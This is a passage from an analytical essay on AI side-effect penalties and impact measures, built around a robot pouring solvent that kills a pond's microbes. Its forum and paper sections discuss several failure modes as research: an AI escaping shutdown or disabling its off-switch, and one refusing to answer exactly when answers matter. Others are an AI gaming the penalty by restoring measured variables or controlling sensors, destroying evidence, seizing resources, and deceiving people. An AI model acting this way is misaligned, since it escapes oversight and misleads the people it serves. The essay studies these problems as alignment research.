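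Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest ignoring which worlds are likely and comparing only the shapes of the two forecasts, such as their variance or number of peaks. In the case of K cells against K different cells, both forecasts are equally flat, so comparing their flatness would show no change. They concede that an AI might produce a forecast formally similar to the baseline while the world itself is concentrated on the AI's goal.

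### Measuring how much the AI matters

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose two measures that don't depend on a list of coarse variables. The first concerns the importance of knowing whether the AI was on. If the AI has little impact, this fact should be no more informative about the future than many other facts. They take a large set U of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds according to some goal, and a large set F of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. The penalty is:

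R = max over u′ in U and S ⊂ F of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here E(u′ | S, X) is the expected score under u′, given the facts in S and that the AI is on. R is the largest change in expected score across all the goals and selections of facts. Different selections matter because the AI might make little difference on average but a large one in particular circumstances.

This measure avoids the 1/K problem. If U contains a function that scores 1 for a clear pond and 0 for a green one, pouring changes its expected score by 0.3, no matter how many share prices the model also tracks. If U contained every function with values between 0 and 1, then for a fixed set of facts, the largest change in expected score would equal the total variation distance.

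Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could choose U so that it probably includes the things humans care about. They would add further functions in case of weaknesses nobody has thought of, and leave out any function that depends directly on whether the AI is on. A good choice of U could therefore include a function that values live microbes.

But the robot can't calculate that function's expected score until its model has a variable for microbes, so the equal-penalty result applies again. The importance measure helps with hidden harms only if writing down U prompts someone to add the missing variable.

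Armstrong's 2012 post contains an earlier version of this idea, which compares how much different facts matter. Ordinarily, the name of the next US president matters more than the possibility that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If a superintelligent AI meant to seize power this year, the order would be reversed. An AI would find it difficult to take over the world using only facts that were going to be important anyway. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013), he called this information-based approach the most promising of his earlier ideas, ahead of grouping worlds. This approach also depends on the AI's world model, because the AI has to know that minds have this weakness before it can calculate how much the weakness matters.

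### Measuring how detectable the AI is

The second alternative counts an AI as low-impact if nobody could later tell whether it had been switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein compare such an AI to someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody can tell from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

To make this precise, they imagine an ideal observer with unlimited ability to reason from evidence. The observer examines the world at a later time, perhaps fifty years on, and compares how probable its findings are under X and under ¬X. An observer who saw every detail might always detect the AI, however little the AI did, so they give the observer only a random sample of the details. They then ask what proportion ρ of the details the observer needs before the sample is, in expectation, more than ten times as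 probable under one hypothesis as under the other. An AI that reshapes the world leaves evidence everywhere, so a small sample is enough.

The formula as printed sets R equal to this smallest proportion. An AI that was easy to detect would then receive a small penalty, the reverse of what was intended. Replacing ρ with 1 − ρ would correct this.

This measure comes closest of any in the paper to being independent of the agent's world model. Its definition refers to everything in the later world, including the microbes. If the observer sampled the pond's sediment, it might well find that the microbes had died out, whether or not the robot's world model represented them.

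However, the robot cannot consult the observer, so it has to estimate the observer's verdict with its own limited probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein write R as an expectation under those probabilities. If the robot thinks that pouring and storing would leave equally detectable evidence, the penalties are equal. It could perhaps reason that liquids released into the open generally affect more things than liquids in sealed containers, and so expect pouring to be easier to detect. But that requires knowledge about which kinds of plan tend to have unmodelled effects, which the definition gives the robot a reason to use but does not provide.

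Detectability also differs from harm. The forgotten Londoner might have poisoned a neighbour who left no record either, and after enough time no observer could tell. An agent can also make itself less detectable by destroying evidence. In the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Different patterns can develop into the same pattern, so an AI could do something substantial and leave the board, a million steps later, exactly as it would have been without the AI. Armstrong finds the game an interesting test case because the AI could do something good and then leave no impact. An AI could also do something harmful and leave no impact in the same way.

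### Harms too small for the list

The variables that Armstrong and Levinstein list would not protect the pond. Killing the microbes has no predictable effect on the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Io or share prices in Shanghai. The earlier figure of e^−1000 depends on each variable having an independent chance of responding. In the pond example, they all fail to respond for the same reason, which is that they are far from a local harm. Adding a variable for the pond's fish might be enough to protect the pond, but adding a billion more distant variables would not help.

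The proposal deliberately makes the penalty insensitive to small effects. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that the AI's own electricity consumption cannot be one of the variables, because it would directly reveal whether the AI was on. The entire county's consumption could be one if the AI's share is lost in the noise. But a harm that changes the county's consumption by no more than the AI does would also be lost in the noise. In 2012, Armstrong similarly required the variables to be unpredictable under small changes and somewhat predictable under large ones.

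An answer in the 2019 forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* notes that a coarse description can stop the positions of air molecules from dominating the penalty. But a coarse description leaves out small harms along with trivial effects, and a list of variables that registered every harm to a pond would need a lot of detail about ponds.

The argument is stronger for large harms. If machines poured solvent into every pond on a continent, fish catches, bird numbers and the price of drinking water would probably change, and a varied list of variables would include some of these. Armstrong's main worry, which applies even to large harms, was that designers might not find enough suitable variables to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave. The choice of variables also matters. Naiff and Goel note that a measure based on large physical objects could treat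 a slight shift in planetary orbits as a larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth.

### Holding the listed variables in place

An agent could also cause a large harm while keeping the listed variables at their baseline values. Armstrong himself noted in 2012 that the disciple might take over the cosmos and still leave GDP, or more plausibly the *measurements* of GDP, almost unchanged.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the penalty would encourage this. The AI's mere existence sets off chaotic effects, and it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them and force the world back onto the coarse-grained path it would have followed without the AI. Weighting the variables differently would not help. In his view, a huge penalty defined over the whole world would obviously produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power.

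Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task score lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty for massive nanotechnology is reliably at least 1 point, the AI does better by staying idle. The remaining difficulty is finding a penalty that is this large for the nanotechnology but still leaves some useful plan with a positive total. Christiano thought this was feasible for an AI confined to a sealed box for an hour, but was more doubtful about Armstrong's broader aim.

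A commenter called Wedrifid then described a case in which even doing nothing seems to have a large effect. Researchers ask an AI whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. The AI works out that the answer would prove a theorem, that the theorem would lead to a new energy technology, and that refusing to answer would show the researchers how significant the question was. Every option has a large and predictable effect, so an AI that must minimize its effects might do something drastic. A reply points out that the proposal compares the AI's output with a blank output produced by a random event. If the AI also gives a blank output and leaves no other evidence of its reasoning, the researchers cannot tell the difference, so the AI gets no penalty. However, the researchers then have an AI that refuses to answer exactly when its answer matters.

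Armstrong accepted this drawback, writing that the AI would output nothing if it could predict how its own success would affect the Dow Jones share index. He proposed basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that the AI could not reduce it by seizing control and then restoring the variables. Another commenter objected that merely using the AI would make the world very different in a hundred million years, whatever the AI did, and suggested giving later moments exponentially less weight. That would also reduce the penalty for a harm whose first trace appears late.

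Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar answer in their paper. They agree that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to whatever values it wanted, but say the measure is meant to catch the AI *before* it begins sweeping changes. This works only if the variables include values from the period when the AI is gaining power, and the AI's own model predicts that gaining power will disturb them. Both conditions seem plausible for an AI that needs factories, money or people's cooperation, but less so for one that could gain control quietly. Armstrong conceded in the 2012 discussion that his approach gave no protection against some kinds of "miracle science".

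Loose definitions make it easier for the agent to keep the variables in place. If a variable is the signal on a wire from Shanghai, the agent can keep it unchanged by controlling the wire. Commenters in 2012 stressed this difference between a thing and an indicator of it, such as the iron in the atmosphere and a sensor's reading. One thought that teaching an AI to care about the iron itself would be much of the work of teaching it to care about human preferences. Armstrong replied that physics and position are far easier to define than love, and that each added indicator rules out some ways of cheating. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent does not deceive itself by tampering with its own model.

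Nobody in the thread could say how likely a loophole was. Armstrong said he would not know where to begin looking for one among a few million constraints. A commenter replied with the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so complicated that it has no *obvious* deficiencies. The commenter guessed that if a much cleverer agent had a 1% chance of success at each attempt, and each attempt took a few days, it would get around a fixed set of constraints within about a year. The 1% is an intuition about contests between people of different intelligence, not a measurement. Armstrong thought that toy problems could test this, and suggested using more measurements than there are bits in the disciple's source code.

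The length of the list is a poor guide to how hard cheating would be. A plan has to satisfy every constraint, but it satisfies most of them without effort because it would never have changed those variables. The agent only has to keep unchanged the variables that its plan would otherwise disturb. That might be millions of variables for a global takeover, but for the solvent it is only the pond's colour. The robot can keep the pond clear by adding the second chemical, which loses it one point.

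## The argument that harms appear as lost abilities

A harm usually matters to someone because of what it stops them from doing. A farmer who has never heard of microbes may still notice that fish no longer survive in the pond. If most serious harms take away abilities, a penalty could measure changes in ability without a variable for everything an agent might damage.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

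Krakovna and colleagues start with how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, the reachability of y from x is:

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and E is the expected value. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching that state.

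The obvious penalty is the difficulty of returning to the baseline, 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the state after the agent's action and s′ is the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead considers every state y in the model and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

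RR = (1/|S|) × sum over y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing. Because reachability is measured separately for each state, the penalty also covers cases where one option replaces another. If an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it could have as much overall control of its surroundings as before, but it could no longer reach any state containing the sushi.

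Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each describing a goal other than the agent's task. For goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal i as well as it can. This is the attainable utility for that goal. The penalty compares action a with doing nothing, written ∅:

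penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

They divide this by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The result is R at each time step.

This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators are about to switch it off. Escaping would leave it far more able to achieve its goals than being switched off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage escape.

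Krakovna and colleagues call both measures *value-difference measures* and give their common form:

d(s; s′) = sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Each x is a source of value, V_x(s) is how much of it the agent could get from state s, w_x is a weight, and f turns the difference into a penalty. In relative reachability, the sources of value are states and f ignores gains. In attainable utility, the sources are goals and f takes the absolute value. Attainable utility can reproduce the reachability values if the designer supplies one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot reach the same state twice in an episode.

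Both measures weight all their sources equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, since people value access to some states much more than others, but they leave this to future work.

Turner and colleagues don't assume the designer has included the correct goal in the set, because they expect abilities to rise and fall together. For example, a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many kinds of widget harder to produce, probably including the kind its designers wanted. In their small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent a side effect that nobody had specified. A penalty based on ability might therefore also protect things that nobody has thought of.

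### Turner's case against measuring the world's state

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alexander Turner argues that impact is something that happens to agents, and that people find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world's state enormously, but it would not matter to anyone.

His main argument concerns ontology, the kinds of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. Suppose people judge impact by comparing descriptions of the world. Their method of comparison either changes with their ontology or stays the same.

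If impact depended on what a person thinks the world consists of, people who are confused about that should also be confused about impact. Turner asks the reader to imagine having no idea what anything is made of, and then receiving a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel as large as it normally does.

Confusion about ontology should not change people's judgements of impact if their view of what they can attain stays the same. But people sometimes conclude from physics that only particles exist and that love therefore cannot exist. Turner remembers having such a crisis and being unsure what was a big deal. He says he no longer knew whether anything was worth attaining, so he couldn't tell whether an event had made anything worthwhile harder to attain.

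This evidence consists of one person's memory and a prediction about readers. It suggests that people can judge the size of a bonus without a theory of matter. However, the imagined person has a concept of money throughout, so the example does not show that anyone can judge the loss of something missing from their ontology. Turner concedes a similar point in a note to the post. He writes that any ontology is fine as long as it lets you "represent what you care about", except one that treats everything as a single state.

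A commenter suggests that people form their concepts around their abilities. Money fifty steps to the left or right counts as "within reach", while money on the Moon or at Alpha Centauri counts as "unreachable", so moving it from the Moon to Alpha Centauri has no impact. The commenter's historical example is land ownership, which once extended upwards without any definite limit, and nobody needed a more exact concept until aircraft began to fly over people's land.

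This suggests that the abstraction map φ should merge two states if the difference between them does not affect what anyone can do. But a robot that considered only its own abilities would merge live microbes with dead ones, because it can empty buckets equally well in both cases. The land example also shows that a distinction can be useless for centuries and then become important.

Another commenter defends measures based on the world's state. The commenter argues that a useful agent ignores the air molecules it displaces, but its model will represent people in some detail if they are so important to its plans that it might need to kill them. A penalty could then use that representation. This seems plausible for people who could obstruct the agent, but it is no reason to expect a variable for microbes, which don't obstruct anything.

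Turner had earlier explicitly required that an impact measure not depend on an agent's ontology. His list of properties that such a measure should have included being "representation-agnostic", meaning that an agent should calculate roughly the same impact if it described its perceptions differently but did the same things with the same effects.

No useful measure can meet this requirement for every representation, because a model with only one state makes every penalty zero. Attainable utility partly meets it. If the goal is a clear pond, the penalty doesn't depend on how many shades of green the model distinguishes. Relative reachability averages over states, so its penalty can depend on the number of shades. But adding a variable for the microbes can change both penalties.

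Turner has since withdrawn the list as a way of grading measures. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that the list should no longer be the "guiding star". He preferred to look directly at how people get an AI to do what they want and which designs do this well.

Turner also separates his theory of impact from any penalty an agent might calculate. In the comments on his post, he calls the theory descriptive because it explains why people find things impactful. It concerns people's abilities and uses their own ontology. A biologist's ontology includes microbes, so the theory predicts that their death would matter to her if she wanted to study them. The penalty in *Conservative Agency* concerns the agent's abilities, and the agent calculates it from its own model. So Turner's theory could be correct even if the robot's penalty for killing the microbes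 were zero.

The same gap came up in the forum discussion of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later work on the attainable utility penalty. A commenter noted that preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals doesn't necessarily preserve other agents' abilities. Turner agreed. He hopes that an agent that keeps its own options open, and freely lets people use them, will in effect preserve people's options too. This would cover anything people could do through the agent, but not the biologist's sample collection, which she does herself and the robot could never do.

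### The pond under an ability penalty

The two-variable model that correctly predicts a 0.3 chance of green water after pouring can be paired with a single auxiliary goal, which scores 1 if the pond is clear at the end and 0 otherwise. If the robot does nothing for now or stores the solvent, it can still achieve a score of 1. After pouring, the best score it can expect is 0.7. The penalty for pouring is therefore 0.3, the same as when the penalty counts changes in colour, because the goal is a preference about colour.

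The table compares this with other cases. Pouring still scores 9 before the penalty and storing scores 7. The figures for attainable utility are average changes per goal, without Turner and colleagues' scaling. "Permanent" means that the robot cannot clear a green pond.

| What the penalty measures | Penalty for storing | Penalty for pouring | The robot stores the solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal "pond clear at the end", green permanent | 0 | 0.3 | if μ > 6.67 |
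| The same goal, but the robot can clear a green pond | 0 | 0 | at no μ |
| Undiscounted reachability of the two colours, green permanent | 0.15 | 0.255 | if μ is between about 19 and 47 |
| Random goals about colour, green permanent | 0.05 | 0.05 | at no μ |
| The same random goals, but the robot can take the solvent back out of the store | 0 | 0.05 | if μ > 40 |

If the robot can clear a green pond, pouring does not reduce its ability to end with a clear pond, so the ability penalty is zero even though the microbes die. A penalty on colour changes would be 0.3 unless the robot actually planned to clear the pond; merely being able to clear it would not avoid the penalty. Discounting helps a little. If clearing the pond takes ten steps and γ = 0.99, pouring reduces the expected reachability of a clear pond by about 0.03, so μ must exceed about 70 to deter it.

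The second chemical from the earlier example creates a similar loophole. Under the colour count, the robot had to give up one point to prevent algae. Under attainable utility, it can pour the solvent and leave the chemical on the shelf, because the calculation assumes that from the next step it would pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it could. Turner and colleagues identify this weakness using the example of an agent that disables its off-switch. To fix it, they simulate several steps of inaction before comparing abilities. By then the pond may be green and the algae chemical useless, so the penalty for pouring returns to 0.3. But this does not help if the robot can still clear the pond after it turns green.

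Relative reachability gives storing a penalty too. Until the solvent is gone, the robot has a 0.3 chance of being able to turn the pond green. Storing removes that chance, so the penalty, averaged over the two colours, is 0.15. If pouring leaves the water clear, the penalty is also 0.15. If the water turns green, the robot has lost a clear pond that it could have had for certain, and the penalty is 0.5. The expected penalty for pouring is therefore 0.255. The robot does nothing if μ is above about 47.

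The random goals give clear and green water independent scores between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. About half of these goals score green water higher, and storing the solvent makes them lose value because it removes the chance of a green pond. Pouring it causes an equal loss, on average, for the other goals. The two penalties are therefore equal, and the robot pours unless μ is so large that it does nothing. If the robot can take the solvent back out of the store, and its model includes this possibility, storing leaves both colours available and only pouring gets a penalty.

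So random goals protect the pond only when the harmful action removes more options than the harmless one. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the harmful action pushes a crate into a corner where the agent can't retrieve it, and a longer route avoids this. The push removes more options than the longer route does, so it isn't surprising that random goals worked there.

If the model included the contents of the store, the robot would also incur a penalty for wasting solvent by pouring it, because it could no longer achieve any goal that requires solvent. That penalty could save the microbes even if the model assigned zero probability to the pond turning green. But the penalty would disappear if the store burned its contents, even though burning the solvent would also spare the microbes.

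The goal "keep the microbes alive" is not in the table because the robot's model cannot express it, and generating goals at random doesn't change this. Turner and colleagues generated goals by giving each state of a grid world a random number between 0 and 1, and those states already included the positions of the crates and vases. A random goal can depend on anything in the state description, but on nothing else.

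### Goals defined on observations

Goals do not have to refer to states. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online post by Turner, defines them on the agent's history of actions and observations. A function u grades the complete history up to some final time m. The attainable utility of taking action a_t after the history h_<t is:

Q_u(h_<t a_t) = Σ_{o_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{o_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m} u(h_1:m) ∏_{k=t}^{m} p(o_k | h_<k a_k)

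The sums cover what the agent might observe at each step, and the maxima mean that it then chooses the best action for u. The formula contains no list of state variables, but it does contain the agent's model, p, which gives the probability of each observation after a given history and action.

This version has an advantage for hidden harms because the history includes the robot's own actions. "Poured, then saw clear water" and "stored, then saw clear water" lead to the same state in the two-variable model, but they are different histories, so p can make different predictions after them.

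Suppose that solvent never changes the colour of the water and that the pond has no fish. The robot has learned from other ponds that newly added fish survive with probability 0.9 normally and 0.2 after someone has poured in solvent. If it does nothing further, it expects to see the same things after pouring as after storing. But for the goal "see live fish in the pond at the end", attainable utility is 0.9 after storing and 0.2 after pouring, so the penalty is 0.7 and the robot stores the solvent if μ exceeds 2.86. It avoids killing the microbes even though it has no variable for them and expects no visible trace of their death.

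This is the strongest argument for looking at abilities, and it limits when the equal-penalty result applies. Two actions can get different penalties even if the model predicts the same future when the agent does nothing after either one. The penalties are equal for all goals only if the model makes the same predictions after both actions, whatever the agent might do next. The robot still needs experience of fish in polluted ponds, and at least one of its goals must involve fish.

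Random goals defined on observations are less likely to help. Turner gives the example of a goal that scores blue pixels highly. Painting a wall yellow barely affects the agent's ability to achieve this goal, because the agent can look at another part of the room. Turner thinks the effect should be small, since a painted wall matters little. But the robot could look away from a green pond just as easily, so the pond would barely affect its ability to achieve the goal either.

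The number of goals can also be very small. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single randomly generated goal in SafeLife and avoided many side effects. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that goal was the output of an encoder that reduced each observation to one number. In the forum discussion of the 2020 paper, a commenter expected such an encoder to miss small but important changes. In a world with many people, killing one might hardly change the number, so the penalty would be small. Turner replied that he didn't understand the encoder well enough to say. He thought distance would be a bigger problem, because a robot's large effect on something a mile away might not show up in any of its auxiliary values. A pond at the far end of a drain could easily be that far away.

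### Goals about things that don't exist

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the earlier comment about world models that include ghosts. The comment leads to a dilemma for Turner's theory. Wentworth asks what an AI should preserve for someone who believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy.

The AI could preserve the person's ability to reach a state in which they *expect* the ghosts to be happy. Wentworth thinks this leads directly to deceit, because anything that makes the person believe the ghosts are happy then counts as success. Or the AI could try to preserve the person's ability to actually make the ghosts happy, but since there are no ghosts, it is unclear which actions would do that.

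Turner agreed and added the case of a person who is about to drive off a cliff and will realize it if they keep thinking. That realization would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that protected the estimate would distract them. He accepted that the formulas were not good enough to serve as an explicit objective. The penalty is meant to avoid this problem by discouraging the AI from catastrophically disempowering people. Such an AI would not obstruct people, but it would not go out of its way to help them.

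Unlike the ghosts, the microbes exist but have no variable. The first half of Wentworth's dilemma still applies to them. If the robot preserves what the pond's owner *believes* she can attain, and she judges the pond by its colour, keeping the water clear would satisfy the penalty just as well as keeping the microbes alive.

Turner's answer is more convincing for large harms than for the pond. An agent that plans to seize resources has to predict that they will make it more capable, or it would have no reason to seize them. Its model therefore includes the gain in ability that the penalty is supposed to measure. Emptying a bucket down a drain gives the robot no comparable gain, and its plan works whether or not it knows about the microbes.

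### Whether the agent needs human concepts

Another commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* objected that an AI could not measure impact in Turner's sense without a detailed understanding of human values and of the ontology people use. An AI without this understanding would either do nothing, to avoid a bad impact, or make many mistakes. The commenter concluded that researchers would first have to make progress on teaching human values to AI systems, and was not sure what a theory of attainable utility would then add to safety.

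A commenter in the thread pointed out that an AI that maximizes a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but an AI that uses slightly wrong goals only to measure its impact probably would not. Rough goals might therefore be enough for measuring impact. Turner agreed, but said that the approach he found most promising did not require learning human values at all.

The reply is persuasive when a goal gives something the wrong weight. If a goal gives clear water half the weight it should, the penalty for turning the pond green is half as large as it should be, and doubling μ corrects it. But a goal built from the robot's two variables includes nothing about the microbes, so there is no penalty for harming them that a larger μ could increase. Rough goals can protect the microbes only if at least one goal depends on something the microbes affect, as the fish goal does, and the model predicts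 that effect.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) relaxes the requirements on goals further by allowing arbitrary scoring functions in place of attainable utilities, while keeping the comparison with a baseline action. It also adjusts the penalty weight as the agent runs, using conformal methods (statistical procedures for controlling error rates). This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds even for a limited number of decisions. The scoring function need not come from the agent's world model, so it could in principle respond to the microbes. But the procedure presumably needs someone or something to report which outcomes were undesirable, so if nobody examined the pond water, the dead microbes would not count towards the rate.

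## The argument that the information must come from outside the model

A designer who expects the model to be incomplete can avoid the equal-penalty result by giving the penalty a source of information besides the model's forecast, such as people's complaints, their answers to questions, or a general caution about anything new.

In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons to expect an agent's model to be incomplete. Side effects are hard to identify before deployment, agents often work in surroundings unlike those they were tested in, and people and cultures differ in which side effects they mind. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

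The survey also points out that feedback reduces what an agent has to know. An agent needs broad general knowledge to identify a harm by itself, but if someone else reports the harm, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger it. The robot with the bucket might not need a variable for microbes if someone told it that pouring solvent down the drain was wrong.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

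In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) let a deployed agent learn its penalty from human feedback or from its own exploration. The agent keeps its existing states, actions and transition rules, and adds only a function R_N(s, a), the penalty for taking action a in model state s. Their *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020) explains that the agent may never observe the harm itself, only a penalty proportional to its severity.

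The agent first collects feedback on particular states and actions. It then fits a statistical model to this feedback to predict penalties for cases nobody has commented on. Finally, it plans again using the predicted penalties.

R_N also depends on the action, so pouring and storing can now get different penalties even though the robot's forecasts for them are identical. If people complain about pouring but not about storing, the robot can learn to avoid the drain without representing what the pouring kills.

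In this method, the user sets a *slack*, the largest loss of task score they will accept to avoid harm. The agent finds the best task score it could achieve, then picks the plan with the lowest penalty among those within the slack of that score. Because the method does not use a weight μ, nobody has to convert the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug into the same units.

The planner finds the smallest slack that avoids all harm by forbidding every action known to be harmful and calculating how far the best task score falls. In the pond example, it falls from 9 to 7, so the slack must be at least 2. With that much slack, the robot stores the solvent as soon as it has learned any positive penalty for pouring, but with less it pours no matter how large the penalty is. For this reason, the researchers do not recommend the method for safety-critical harms.

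*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the fullest description of the tests, which used two simulated domains on 15 × 15 grids. In one, a robot pushes a box to a goal, with a penalty of 10 for each push over one kind of surface and 5 for each push over another. In the other, a car can move slowly at a cost of 2 or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The results are averages over 100 trials.

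| Feedback | What the agent receives | Results and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen states and actions | Much less harm after 500 queries, but people can rarely state exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A "no" for every harmful action it asks about | Much less harm after 500 queries, but mild and severe harms look the same |
| Lenient approval | A "no" only for severely harmful actions | The agent never learns about mild harms |
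| Corrections | A better action whenever a watching person objects | Few samples needed, but the person has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | Complete examples of a person doing the task | Some harm can remain even with more examples, which leave out many states |
| Exploration | Penalties for actions it tries in a simulator | Less harm after a moderate number of episodes, but the designer has to specify the penalties |

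Strict approval did worse when the robot had to cause some harm to reach its goal, because the robot could not tell which harm was smaller.

The researchers also tested a modified version of Krakovna and colleagues' penalty on deviations from a baseline. It performed poorly with a model of the harm learned from random queries, regardless of the number of queries. With a perfect model of the harm, it did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result. Because the researchers had to adapt the method to their setting, these results are weak evidence against the original. But they suggest that learning about the harm was harder than finding a formula for using that knowledge.

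The experiments cover only harms that follow an action immediately and every time. A pond that turns green weeks after the robot has left is a harder case, because someone has to connect the complaint with the right action and, if there are several agents, with the right agent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider agents that receive one joint penalty for harm they cause together. If three robots had used the same drain, a report of dead microbes would not show which one had poured in the solvent.

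### Asking before changing a feature

Feedback on an action often arrives after the damage. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent asks the user beforehand. It sorts the features in its model into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, it treats the features it is unsure about as forbidden too, and looks for the best plan that changes no forbidden feature.

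In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Every other reasonable route goes through a door the robot would have to open, and the shorter ones also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. The user knows what is in the boxes and whether dirt on the carpet matters.

To avoid tedious questions, the robot works out which answers could affect its plan. It first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature it is unsure about. This plan dirties the carpet, so the robot puts the carpet on a list. It then forbids that change and plans again, which adds a box and the door to the list. It repeats this until it finds no new features. No best plan changes a third box or another door, so the robot does not ask about them.

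If the robot may ask only one question, about at most k features, it asks the one with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most the robot could lose by asking that question when another would have led to a better plan. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets on a 6 × 6 grid, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing a question was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

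*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) handles cases where the agent has no plan that it knows to be safe. The agent tries to find one, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

The method assumes that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings and lacks only the user's opinion of the possible changes. The robot with the bucket doesn't have a complete model. If its model has no rule connecting the drain to the pond's colour, its best plan appears to change only the bucket, which it is allowed to change. The robot therefore finds nothing to ask the user about and pours.

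If the model does predict a 0.3 chance of green water, the robot treats the colour as forbidden and stores the solvent. It might also ask the pond's owner for permission to turn the water green. If she doesn't know that green water means dead microbes, she may say she doesn't mind. The robot would then pour the solvent with her permission, although she would have objected to killing the microbes.

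### Treating the given reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the missing information from the reward function the designer wrote, which the agent already has. It treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants. The function is good evidence only about the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with no lava, and her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive through any lava it meets. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so the lack of a penalty is not evidence that she considers lava harmless.

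To formalize this, the researchers assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in training. Let w be the weights that the designer truly gives to each kind of terrain, and w̃ the weights she wrote down. Let f(w̃) be the average amount of each terrain that a robot crosses in training when it follows w̃. Then:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(b × w·f(w̃))

Here w·f(w̃) is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces, and b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w, given the w̃ she wrote.

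No training map contains lava, so the lava entry in f(w̃) is zero for every w̃ she might have written. The true weight on lava therefore does not affect the formula. If the robot's initial beliefs treat this weight as independent of the others, its beliefs about the weight do not change.

The robot also needs to respond to this uncertainty. Suppose it initially thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, and that crossing lava would save 2 points of travel. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes its expected score takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case score. The shortcut scores badly if the weight is −10, so the robot goes around.

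Like a side-effect penalty, worst-case planning needs a reference point to compare outcomes with. If the designer sets the value of one action to zero under every possible reward, the robot picks that action unless another is better under all of them. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average mix of terrain on the training maps worked best, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

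Their most relevant experiment gives the robot no variable for lava. The robot receives 50 numbers for each map cell, and each terrain type produces a different distribution of these numbers. In one version, the designer fits a reward function directly to the numbers, using 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. In the other, she trains a classifier that labels every cell as grass, dirt or target, then assigns a reward to each label. Lava covers 5% of the test maps.

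The robot avoided lava about as well with the raw numbers as it did when it had a lava variable. Every method did much worse with the classifier, because the robot could mistake a lava cell for the target.

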